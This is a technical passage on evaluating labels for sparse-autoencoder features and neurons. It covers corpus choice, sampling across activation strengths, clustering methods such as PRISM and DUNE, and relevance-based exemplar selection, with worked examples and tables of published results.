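In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built partly random SAEs for two fully trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the most successful version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The labels of this version's features scored 0.87 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

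The restriction still leaves room for decoder directions to change, so this result is weaker evidence that training an SAE adds little than it first appears. Training can move a direction so that it has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. The encoder was also free to learn, which matters more for labels. It determines which inputs activate a feature, and therefore the exemplars, so near-random decoder directions do not make the exemplars random.

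Korznikov and colleagues also tried the reverse, fixing the encoder's weights at random values and training the rest. Each feature then responds to a random direction in the model's activations, much like the random directions in BERT. Only about 30% of these features had labels scoring above 0.7.

That is far below the 82% of random directions in which Bolukbasi's annotators saw a pattern, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because both the models and the tests differ. The annotators looked for a common property in ten top sentences. Korznikov and colleagues wrote their labels from up to 15 top sequences, then tested them on 50 sequences that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 that did not. Finding a property that ten extreme examples share is much easier than finding one that predicts when a feature fires.

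Both studies show that researchers cannot infer, as they commonly do, that a model has learned a concept and uses it just because a feature has coherent exemplars and a high label score. The label may correctly describe when the feature fires, but researchers need other evidence, such as the effect of changing the feature, to show that the model relies on it. Neither study shows that SAE features in trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues expressly reject that conclusion, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs.

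### Is one varied corpus enough?

One reply to the BERT result is that its four corpora were too narrow and a single varied corpus would have prevented the illusion. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, make this case for what they call next-token neurons. The output weights of such a neuron closely match the model's vector for one token, so whenever the neuron fires, it makes that token more likely to come next. These weights give researchers a clue to the neuron's meaning that does not depend on any corpus.

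Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They report the origins of 50 of these sets, all of which drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets and 36 of which drew on four or more. A pattern that appears in code, novels and research papers is less likely to be an artifact of one corpus.

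The argument is convincing for these neurons, but the researchers had selected them for their connection to a single token. They also admit that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The BERT data suggest that this would happen often. In 62% of the comparisons between two corpora, all of the top ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any sentence from the other, so a merged ranking would have taken all ten exemplars from the same corpus. A varied corpus helps only if the exemplars are also varied, and one way to ensure this is to rank each part of the corpus separately.

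Taking repeated samples from one corpus does not solve the problem either, since someone who resampled the Quora questions a thousand times could keep finding songs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) offers statistical guarantees for labels, but these assume that all the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

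### Features that belong to one domain

A second reply is that a feature may be specific to one kind of text. If a feature fires on song titles in Quora questions and never fires on Wikipedia or novels, the label based on Quora examples is correct and examples from the other corpora add nothing to it.

SAE features make this easier to check than BERT's neurons do. Every sentence gives a BERT neuron some activation, so a ranking always returns ten sentences, even from a corpus unrelated to what the neuron represents. An SAE feature can be zero throughout a corpus, in which case the researcher knows it has no exemplars there. For neurons, researchers can compare the sizes of the activations across corpora. If the top Wikipedia sentences activate a neuron far less than the top Quora questions do, the Wikipedia pattern may not matter much. If the activations are similar, a label that mentions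 only songs is incomplete.

Some features seem to be limited to a domain. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 SAE features that researchers had labeled by hand, 101 of them as "plural nouns". Notes on some of these features add that they activate in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". Anyone who took exemplars only from algebra textbooks would probably miss a restriction to algebra, because every exemplar would be about algebra whether or not the feature required it. The label "plural nouns" would do well on a test drawn from the same textbooks, but elsewhere it would also fit thousands of plural nouns that don't activate the feature.

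Other labels still fit when the corpus changes. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that fires when the model is about to produce a specific number or date that is probably made up. The researchers wrote this label from answers based on supplied documents, then found the same pattern in the feature's top examples from the much more varied text used to train the SAE, including clinical dialogues and German telecom statements. This is encouraging, although they inspected only top examples in the second corpus. They also had GPT-5 predict the feature's activation from the label, with a correlation of 0.67, but that test used 24 cases from the first corpus.

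Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a corpus that resembles the network's training data. Such a corpus is sensible for describing a feature in general, since the training data shaped the feature. It is less suitable if the feature will be used to monitor a model in, say, a hospital. Clinical notes may make up a tiny part of the training data, so a label that is right about nearly everything else could still be wrong about them.

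## Sampling from the whole activation range

An explainer that sees only the few contexts that activate a feature most may give it too narrow a label, even if the corpus is well chosen. Random and stratified sampling both draw contexts from the whole activation range. Stratified sampling divides that range into bands, which can either contain equal numbers of contexts or cover equal ranges of activation. This choice matters a great deal when most activations are weak.

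### Equal counts or equal widths

Suppose 10,000 contexts activate an invented feature, and the share of them with an activation above x is e⁻ˣ. The strongest activation is then close to 10, but half of the activations are below 0.7. Only about 67 contexts, or 0.7%, exceed 5, which is half the maximum. A researcher who wants 40 exemplars could pick them in several ways:

| Rule | Exemplars above half the maximum | Chance of having none |
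|---|---|---|
| The 40 strongest | 40 | 0% |
| Uniform random | 0.3 on average | 76% |
| Four from each tenth of the ranking | 0.3 on average | 76% |
| Up to four from each of ten bands of equal width | About 15 of 35 | Almost 0% |

Sampling by tenths of the ranking does no better than random sampling here, because the top tenth starts at an activation of 2.3 and only 7% of its contexts exceed 5. Sampling from equal-width bands of activation includes many more strong activations, but it yields only 35 exemplars because the top two bands together contain about three contexts.

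Random sampling also produces many exemplars in which the feature barely activates. On the 0-to-10 scale that OpenAI's researchers used, an activation below 0.5 would round to 0 for this feature. About 39% of the activating contexts fall below that level, so around 16 of 40 random exemplars would look to the explainer as if the feature had not fired.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from bands of equal width across each feature's activation range. They did this because their earlier work had concentrated on the strongest examples, and many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone reads their weaker activations. They gave Claude 2, which wrote the explanations, 49 examples per feature: ten from the top band, two from each of 12 lower bands, five chosen at random, and ten that showed the feature's top tokens in other contexts.

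The human ratings described earlier used 11 bands of equal width. The median band of an SAE feature scored 12 out of 14, although stronger bands fit the interpretations better than weaker ones. This median is a poor guide to how well an interpretation fits a typical activation, because some bands can contain far more activations than others. For the invented feature above, the lowest two bands would contain 84% of the activating contexts. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same problem with Anthropic's later work and suggests printing the share of activations beside each band. It gives a by-eye estimate that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits fewer than 10% of that feature's activations.

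### A comparison on 500 features

Paulo and colleagues compared three sampling rules on more than 500 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the explainer wrote one label from the strongest contexts, one from random activating contexts and one from contexts spread across the tenths of the activation ranking. They tested the labels as described earlier, using ten activating contexts from each tenth and 100 non-activating contexts.

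Besides fuzzing and detection, they used an embedding score. A small model turns the label and every test context into vectors, then ranks the contexts by similarity to the label. The score is the probability that a context that activates the feature ranks above one that doesn't. The table gives the median score for each rule, with labels taken from other features as a baseline.

| Source of the exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
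|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest contexts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating contexts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Tenths of the ranking | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Baseline: mismatched labels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling from the whole range improved fuzzing and detection scores slightly, about as much as showing the explainer 40 exemplars instead of ten, and less than using Llama 70B as the explainer instead of Llama 8B. Scores varied much more between features. For labels based on the tenths, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.69 to 0.87. Random and stratified sampling gave nearly the same results, as expected when the bands contain equal numbers of contexts.

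The labels from the strongest contexts did best on the embedding score, possibly because a narrow label usually names a concrete subject, which makes it easier to match with a text by similarity.

The medians differ only slightly because two larger effects partly cancel out. Labels from the strongest contexts were better at rejecting silent contexts, presumably because a narrow label fits fewer texts by accident. But they missed more of the activating contexts, especially in the weakest tenths. The other labels also did worse on weak activations, but their accuracy fell less steeply.

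### Too narrow, or too vague to use

The "buffers" feature shows what can go wrong when the explainer sees only the strongest contexts, but Paulo and colleagues also describe a feature for which sampling from the whole range was much worse. When shown the strongest contexts, the explainer wrote that the feature responds to food and food-related events, often leftovers. When shown contexts from the whole range, it wrote that the feature's tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which could describe almost any English sentence. The food label scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection, while the vague one scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely above chance.

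The detection accuracy of 0.89 suggests that many of this feature's weak activations are also related to food. Detection accuracy averages the share of activating contexts that the scorer recognizes and the share of silent contexts that it rejects. Even if the scorer rejected every silent context, it must have recognized at least 78% of the activating contexts to reach 0.89. Only 10% of the activating contexts came from the strongest tenth, so the food label also fit most of the weaker ones. The weaker exemplars probably had the same meaning in a less obvious form, which the explainer failed to identify.

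An explainer can therefore write a label that is too vague even when the exemplars are representative. A better explainer might solve this problem with the same exemplars, but it would not help with buffers, because the strongest contexts contained no evidence of the feature's other uses.

### Why a test on strong activations hides the loss

A hypothetical example with two labels, scored by detection, shows how much testing only the strongest activations can mislead. With the narrow label, the scorer recognizes 95% of the contexts in the strongest tenth of activations, but this rate falls evenly to 35% in the weakest tenth. It also rejects 95% of the contexts where the feature is inactive. With the broad label, the scorer recognizes between 90% and 60% of the activating contexts and rejects 88% of the inactive ones.

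| Test contexts | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tenths, plus silent contexts | 80% | 81.5% |
| Strongest tenth only, plus silent contexts | 95% | 89% |

The second test removes the contexts where the narrow label fails and keeps those where the feature is inactive, on which the narrow label does better. This reverses the ranking of the labels. Paulo and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations often combined the most strongly activating contexts with random ones.

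But a test that covers the whole range isn't neutral either. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo study, published an earlier comparison using SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. The group also found that labels from the strongest examples were too narrow, and remarked that scores should be expected to rise when the exemplars match the test contexts. This match may account for part of the advantage of whole-range sampling in both studies. A test with ten contexts from each tenth also gives a barely detectable activation as much weight as the strongest one. Whether that is reasonable depends on what weak activations represent.

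### Are weak activations noise?

One view is that weak activations are mostly errors. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) calls the features that Templeton and colleagues found "leaky" because they sometimes activate on irrelevant text and sometimes activate only weakly on relevant text. Burget would trust them only above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on Anthropic's plots, which is close to the proposal to ignore everything below half the maximum. A cutoff would address the first problem but worsen the second, because it would also discard relevant text that activates the feature weakly.

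Bricken and colleagues suggest that errors could arise when an SAE feature points in a slightly different direction from the one it should have learned. The feature then also picks up a little of whatever lies in the direction of the error, which produces small activations on unrelated inputs. On relevant inputs, the main signal is much larger and hides the error.

Their feature for Arabic script seems to fit this account. When the feature was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. They then trained a second language model from a different random start, and the matching feature in its SAE was more specific at low activations. EleutherAI likewise found that weak activations were less closely related to a feature's apparent meaning, especially in smaller SAEs. If the amount of unrelated activity changes with the training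 run and the size of the SAE, at least some of it probably comes from the SAE, and researchers can learn little about the model from that part.

Even weak activation of the feature, though noisy, was strong evidence of Arabic. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens that weakly activated the feature, about 190 times its 0.13% share of the training data.

Some apparent noise also comes from the test used to detect it. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues checked activations with a simple program that recognized strings of the letters A, C, G and T. At low activations, the feature and the program often disagreed. When the researchers read a sample of the disagreements, all but two involved DNA that the program had missed, for example because of a space between the letters. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-", a prefix that introduces a DNA sequence.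 When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting the letters that followed.

This last result supports the opposing view, that weak activations are part of a feature's meaning because later parts of the model use them. Similarly, switching off the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script even where the activation was about half as strong as in the top examples, though the effect was smaller there. A cutoff at half the maximum would remove many activations like these.

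In the online discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a participant says that removing small activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing large ones. The participant adds that a model might represent something like deception through several features that are each only weakly active, which researchers would miss if they ignored weak activations. As evidence against this idea, the participant notes that when Anthropic switched off a feature for errors in code, Claude predicted the output of faulty code as if there were no error. This suggests that Claude did not rely on a backup representation spread across other features.

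More recent work gives only indirect evidence. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studied a model that sorts news articles by topic. One of its SAE features fires on sports statistics. At every activation level, the model gave articles that activated this feature a high probability of being about sports. This would be expected if the weak activations were meaningful, but the same result could occur if the feature also fired on irrelevant words in sports articles.

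*From What to How* (2025) examines SAE features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that features with stronger top activations tend to be easier to interpret. This is a comparison between different features, with the interpretability of each measured from its 20 strongest images, so it doesn't show whether a given feature's weak activations mean the same as its strong ones.

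How seriously to take a weak activation also depends on the SAE's design. The SAE that Kerrigan and colleagues trained keeps only the eight largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Even a weak activation in such an SAE was larger than thousands of others on the same token, which is a reason to take it seriously. But if only five features fit a token, the SAE may fill the remaining three places with features that barely apply.

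### What a cutoff would remove

A cutoff at half the maximum can also remove many examples of a feature's weaker meaning. The invented feature with two meanings from the first section fires on 100 contexts of kind A, with a mean activation of 10, and 900 of kind B, with a mean of 6. Its strongest activation will be about 12.5, so the cutoff is about 6.25. This removes around 540 of the 900 B contexts, even though none of them is noise.

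The cutoff also depends on the size of the corpus, because a larger corpus usually has a higher maximum activation. With 100 times as many contexts of both kinds, the strongest activation would be about 13.9 and the cutoff about 6.9. The cutoff would then remove 82% of the B contexts, even though the feature would be the same.

How much weak activations matter depends on what the label is for. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* contrasts two uses. Someone who wants to steer a model by holding a feature at ten times its maximum mainly needs to know what strong activations mean. But if the goal is to shut a model down whenever a "code error" feature fires, the meaning of weak activations matters too, because they could set off many false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but would also miss some real errors.

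A reply to Burget calls for a thorough study of what happens when researchers remove weak activations from a trained SAE. The most useful version would compare this with removing the same total activation from strong cases. Otherwise, weak activations could seem unimportant just because each one is small, or important just because there are so many. Their importance may well differ between features.

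### Mixed recipes

Many researchers combine several rules instead of choosing one. EleutherAI tried a mix of 20 contexts from the strongest 200 and 20 from the whole range. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their explainers up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the ranking. They tested the labels on up to 50 activating contexts from all four quarters and 50 random non-activating ones, taken from separate articles. A mix gives the explainer a clear pattern to start from and weaker cases to check it against, which could prevent both the "buffers" failure and the food failure.

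This mix can still leave a gap in the middle of the range. For the invented feature with 10,000 activating contexts, the ten strongest examples would all have activations above about 6.9. Of the other 20 examples, only about one would fall between 3 and 6.9, and nearly all the rest would be weaker. If the feature had a separate meaning at moderate strength, the explainer might get one example of it or none. Bands of equal width would cover this part much better. Delisle and Tan used the same recipe throughout, so their scores don't show whether the mix was better than a simpler rule.

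*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) combines the strongest activations with a separate importance-weighted sample. In such a sample, a context's chance of selection is usually proportional to its activation. For the feature with two meanings, A contexts account for 1,000 of the 6,400 units of total activation, or about 16%. A weighted sample of 20 would come mostly from B but include about three A contexts on average. It would miss A entirely in about 3% of draws, compared with 12% for a uniform sample.

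Mixed recipes need enough activating contexts to fill every part of the sample. The study discards any feature that has no activations left once its strongest ones are set aside, because a second sample would overlap with the first. This precaution is reasonable, but the resulting scores don't cover the rarest features.

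## Grouping examples to find several meanings in one feature

Sampling from the whole activation range can give the explainer examples of a second meaning. But an explainer that has to write a single label may still ignore them if they are a small minority.

Researchers can also miss a second meaning before they group anything, because the exemplar set contains no example of it. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) describes a likely case in the image classifier ResNet-18. The validation images that most activated one neuron showed several things it responds to, but not spiders. The researchers noticed the spiders only when they generated images to both activate the neuron and resemble a chosen class.

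Several research groups have tried to improve explanations by sorting the exemplars into clusters and treating each cluster as a separate meaning. This can reveal a meaning that the explainer would otherwise have missed, but not one that is absent from the exemplars.

### How PRISM works

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, PRISM, has four steps:

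1. **Sampling.** They cut web pages into excerpts of 512 tokens and compute the feature's mean activation on each. They keep 1,000 excerpts, evenly spaced between the 99th and 100th percentiles.
2. **Clustering.** A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the vectors into five clusters. It places five centers, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle.
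3. **Labeling.** From each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation, with the most active tokens marked, and writes one short label.
4. **Comparing the labels.** The encoder turns the five labels into vectors too. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs of labels. Despite its name, a high score suggests a single meaning and a low score suggests several.

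The clustering step compares whole excerpts, but the feature may respond to only a few tokens in each. Suppose a neuron responds to dates. Excerpts about cooking, football and law can all contain dates, but the encoder will probably place them far apart. The explainer then receives three clusters with different subjects and may produce three labels for a neuron with one meaning.

### A neuron that OpenAI thought might have one meaning

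Such results are hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but its PRISM labels include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns". Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to very diverse concepts.

They may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits the labels. Numbers and the article "a" both indicate quantity, and personal stories are full of both, so a neuron that responds to quantity words could receive all three labels. A researcher could test this by writing personal opinions without numbers or articles and checking whether the neuron still activates. Kopf and colleagues' benchmark doesn't settle the question, because its GPT-2 XL neurons came from layers 0, 20 and 40.

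### Is the best of five labels better than one?

In that benchmark, Gemini wrote ten texts for each label, and the researchers compared the feature's mean activation on these texts and on 1,000 random texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a text written for the label activates the feature more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers tested about 60 features per model. They compared PRISM with methods that produce one label per feature, using OpenAI's 2023 method for GPT-2 XL and the newer Output-Centric method for the other models.

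| Features | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The figure of 0.85 for GPT-2 XL comes from testing five labels per neuron and keeping the highest score. Kopf and colleagues measured how much this selection helps by giving each neuron five labels written for other features. The best of these five scored 0.65 on average, slightly more than the 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, and the difference is still clear, so at least one of PRISM's five labels usually fits a GPT-2 XL neuron. However, a typical PRISM label is no better than the older single label.

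Showing that a neuron has two meanings requires two good labels. The table allows a rough check, because the average of the four remaining labels follows from the other two numbers:

(5 × 0.65 − 0.85) / 4 = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.49 for the mismatched labels, so PRISM's remaining labels for GPT-2 XL contain some information about the neuron. For the other three models, the remaining labels average between 0.40 and 0.50, no better than chance. The SAE scores may be somewhat too low, since the formula counts a tie as a failure and an SAE feature can be zero on both texts. Even the 0.60 for GPT-2 XL doesn't show that a neuron has a second meaning, because some of the remaining labels may just reword the best one.

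For the Gemma Scope features, even the best of PRISM's five labels scored lower than the single label. This result gives no reason to prefer PRISM for those features, though the confidence intervals overlap too widely to show that PRISM is worse.

The polysemanticity score has a similar problem. For Llama's neurons, the five labels were often nearly as different from each other as randomly chosen labels. But these labels had an average AUC of only 0.52, which suggests that many of them were wrong. Five wrong labels will usually disagree, so the differences may not mean that the neurons respond to many unrelated things.

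Kopf and colleagues also compared the score with human judgment. One co-author labeled the clusters for six features without seeing Gemini's labels, then rated how similar each feature's five meanings were. The ratings correlated highly with the score, but six cases and one rater from the team are weak evidence. The rater was also given the clusters, so the comparison couldn't show whether the texts in each cluster belonged together. Gemini's labels tended to include more context than the human's. If Gemini mentions a different context for each cluster, the labels become less similar and the feature seems to have more meanings than it does.

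### What a fixed number of clusters can hide

PRISM always makes five clusters, however many meanings a feature has. Kopf and colleagues chose five to balance readability with coverage, and they rely on the polysemanticity score to detect redundant clusters. They leave the effect of other numbers of clusters to future work.

K-means with five clusters can miss a meaning even when a feature has only two. It tries to minimize the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centers, and large groups contribute most to that total. Suppose 980 excerpts share one meaning and vary along some direction, such as formality, with a standard deviation of 1. Another 20 excerpts have a different meaning and lie 5 units away in a perpendicular direction. With only two clusters available, giving the 20 excerpts their own cluster reduces the total by 490. Cutting the large group in half reduces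 it by more than 600, so k-means separates formal from informal texts and leaves the second meaning mixed in with the first. Five clusters make this less likely, but a large group that varies in several ways can be split across all five.

The labeling step can then hide the small group again. The explainer receives only the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation in each cluster, so if a cluster mixes meanings, it may receive no examples of a meaning whose excerpts activate the feature less strongly.

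PRISM also ignores 99% of the excerpts from the start. This matters most for neurons that are active on nearly all text, because the top 1% contains only their strongest activations. For a rare SAE feature, the top 1% can include every activation, however weak. But if the feature fires in only one excerpt per 1,000, about 900 of the 1,000 sampled excerpts would not activate it at all, unless the researchers filter those out.

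On GPT-2 XL, Kopf and colleagues found that sampling from the top 25% instead of the top 1% left the best-of-five score at 0.85, while sampling from the bottom 25% reduced it to 0.69. These results provide little evidence about weaker meanings. With the wider range, the explainer still received only the most active excerpts in each cluster. And even a correct label for excerpts in the bottom quarter should score badly, because the test gives high scores only to labels whose texts activate the neuron more than random texts do.

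### Grouping by what activates the neuron

Researchers had already used clustering to separate the meanings of individual neurons in image networks. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in the classifier Inception V3, from a set of 130 images per ImageNet class. They described each image by the activations of all 2,048 channels in the neuron's layer and merged similar images into clusters until the remaining clusters were farther apart than a chosen threshold. They then averaged each cluster to get a direction meant to represent one meaning.

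Choosing a threshold in this method has much the same effect as fixing the number of clusters. One neuron responds to underwater scenes, some of which show scuba divers. At a threshold of 15, the scenes with divers form their own cluster, but above about 17 they merge with the others. Both groupings seem reasonable, which suggests that the number of meanings depends partly on how finely a researcher wants to divide them.

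A rule about cluster size can also remove a meaning. For another neuron, the top images showed apples, sports and, in three cases, a net-like pattern. O'Mahony and colleagues discard clusters with fewer than five images, so they dropped the nets. After they removed outliers as well, only 52 of the 100 images remained. Eight people then tested the results for the first eight neurons. They always identified the image that came from a different cluster direction, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the meanings the method kept are coherent, but the participants could not notice the ones it had dropped.

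Another difficulty is that a layer's activations describe everything in a picture, including things that the neuron ignores. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) instead groups images by how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the neuron's activation. It estimates each contribution by multiplying the unit's activation by the neuron's sensitivity to that unit.

A small invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a neuron adds up the activations of a "fur" unit and a "hedge" unit and ignores a "grass" unit. Three photographs activate it equally:

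| Photograph | Unit activations (fur, hedge, grass) | Contributions to the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 6, 0, 9 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Maze with a lawn | 0, 6, 9 | 0, 6, 0 |

Grouping by activations would put the dog on the lawn with the maze, because their activations are about 8.5 units apart, while those of the two dogs are 9 units apart. But the two dogs have identical contributions.

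Dreyer and colleagues applied k-means with two clusters to the top 100 images for neurons in three ResNet classifiers. They found some neurons that respond to both lipstick and boars, and others that respond to both printed letters and orcas. To evaluate the clusters, they cropped each image to the relevant part and measured visual similarity with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Clusters based on contributions were more distinct than clusters based on activations, including with three, four or five clusters.

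Splitting a neuron's examples into two clusters clearly helped for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons examined in ResNet-50, and most of the others seemed to have one meaning. But at least two neurons seemed to have three meanings, which two clusters could not separate properly.

One of their examples also shows how grouping by appearance can create a false second meaning. A neuron responds to dog ears and toy windmills, apparently because both are triangular, but CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills. PRISM's sentence encoder could cause the same error with texts, since it also compares exemplars without any information about why the neuron responded.

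Language-model researchers can also avoid this by using contributions. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) multiplies each entry of a neuron's input vector by the neuron's weight for that entry, then clusters highly activating texts by the results. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead breaks the activating texts into short segments before clustering them. This should reduce the influence of unrelated subject matter, but the method still groups the segments by meaning.

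### Using 400,000 examples instead of 100

A neuron's top 100 images are unlikely to include examples of a meaning that activates it only weakly. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) use a much larger set. For each neuron in the image model DINOv2, they take two random patches from every ImageNet training image and keep the 400,000 patches with the highest activations, or about 16% of the total. They scale each patch's vector of contributions to the same length so that strong activations don't dominate the clustering.

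Bağcı and colleagues group examples with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups and leaves scattered points out, so the number of clusters can differ between neurons. The published examples have between one and eight clusters. The researchers then divide the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits, one per cluster, whose activations add up exactly to the neuron's original activation.

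They measured two things on separate images. The first was the similarity of the 100 images that most activated a subunit, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second was how well a single concept predicted a subunit's activation, expressed as a correlation across all test images, including those that activated it weakly.

| Units tested | Similarity of top images | Correlation with one concept |
|---|---|---|
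| Original neurons | 36 | 0.10 |
| Neurons split at random | 36 | 0.13 |
| Split with k-means | 53 | 0.36 |
| Split with HDBSCAN | 65 | 0.34 |

Random splitting hardly helped, so the improvement comes from the clusters and not just from having more units. Letting the number of clusters vary made the top images more similar but did not predict activations any better over the whole range. Judging the methods only by their top images would therefore overestimate the advantage of HDBSCAN. A correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation in a typical subunit unexplained.

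This larger sample can include fairly weak activations, but HDBSCAN needs at least 1,000 patches to form a cluster. A meaning that accounts for fewer than one in 400 of the selected patches therefore cannot get its own subunit.

Weak activations remained a problem when Bağcı and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. When a subunit counted as active above 1% of its maximum, labels for some SAE features predicted activity better than the subunits' labels did. With the cutoff at 25%, the subunits' labels did better than those of every other method tested. The subunits' labels seem to describe moderate and strong activations much better than the weakest ones.

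### Different meanings at different strengths

If each meaning has its own typical activation strength, researchers could separate meanings by strength instead of clustering the examples. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, test this idea with texts that people have already sorted into categories, such as news about world affairs, sports, business and technology. For each neuron and category, they compute the mean activation μ and the standard deviation σ, and assign the category this range:

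μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

Activations for a single category roughly followed a bell curve. In Haider and colleagues' figures, the overlap between the curves for different categories depends heavily on the model, although they describe it as often small. In a version of BERT trained to sort encyclopedia articles, 86% of the comparisons between categories had an overlap below 25%. In Llama 3.2 3B, which had no such training, 56% of comparisons between news categories had an overlap above 50%, as did 76% of comparisons between emotions.

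The ranges overlap even more easily than the curves, because they are so wide. If two categories have the same σ and their means differ by one σ, their ranges share 80% of their width. The ranges separate completely only when the means are at least 5σ apart.

Haider and colleagues then tested whether they could use the ranges to remove a category from a model. They set highly active neurons to zero, either always or only when the activation fell within the category's range. In Llama, both methods reduced accuracy on the chosen news category by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when the neurons were always set to zero and by 48 points when they were set to zero only within the range. Activation strength therefore carries some information about the category, but far too little to separate the categories cleanly.

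The researchers also read texts from different parts of a neuron's activation range. One Llama neuron had average activations on technology stories about computer chips, while stories near the top of its range mentioned business matters such as subscription plans. The evidence for this shift is weak because the language model that identified the themes was given the categories and the part of the range each text came from.

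Unlike PRISM, this approach uses every labeled text, so it can describe a meaning that activates a neuron weakly. But it can find only the meanings somebody listed in advance. If a neuron responds to quotations, and quotations are common in sports reports, the analysis will assign the neuron a range for sports.

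## Ranking examples by their relevance to the output

A feature can activate strongly on an input even when the rest of the model does not use that activation. Sampling examples from the whole activation range or grouping them by meaning will not reveal this, because activations show only how the feature responds to an input, not what the rest of the model does with the response.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An image classifier has a feature for stripes and a feature for metal, and one neuron combines them into a score for the class "tiger":

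tiger score = max(0, stripes − 2 × metal)

On a photograph of a striped delivery van, the stripes feature activates at 10 and the metal feature at 8. The sum is 10 − 16 = −6, so the score is 0, and it would also be 0 without the stripes. On a photograph of a tiger behind thin bars, stripes is 4, metal is 1 and the score is 2. If researchers rank the images by how strongly they activate the stripes feature, the van comes first, even though its stripes don't affect the score.

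### Tracing an output back to its sources

To estimate relevance, a feature's contribution to the output on one input, Achtibat and colleagues use an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from one output, such as the score for a class, and divides its value among the features that produced it. Working backward through the network, each neuron passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the neuron's sum:

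Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, zⱼ is the sum of aᵢwᵢⱼ over all of neuron j's inputs, and Rⱼ is neuron j's relevance. A feature's relevance is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds into.

For the tiger behind bars, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. If the neuron's relevance is also 2, stripes receives (4 / 2) × 2 = 4 and metal receives (−2 / 2) × 2 = −2. The two values add up to 2, so no relevance is lost. The negative value means the metal counted against "tiger". For the van, the neuron is off and passes nothing back, so both features have a relevance of 0.

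The formula becomes unstable when zⱼ is close to zero. Researchers therefore use modified versions, often different ones for different parts of a network, and the resulting relevance depends partly on which they choose.

Achtibat and colleagues then use relevance to pick exemplars, a method they call Relevance Maximization. For each image, they either sum a channel's relevance over all positions or take the largest value, as other researchers do with activations. They keep the images with the highest scores. In the example above, the tiger now ranks ahead of the van.

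### Relevant to which output?

A feature's activation depends only on the input, but its relevance also depends on which output the calculation starts from. In an image classifier, researchers can start from the correct class, the class the network predicted or any other class, and each choice can produce different exemplars for the same feature.

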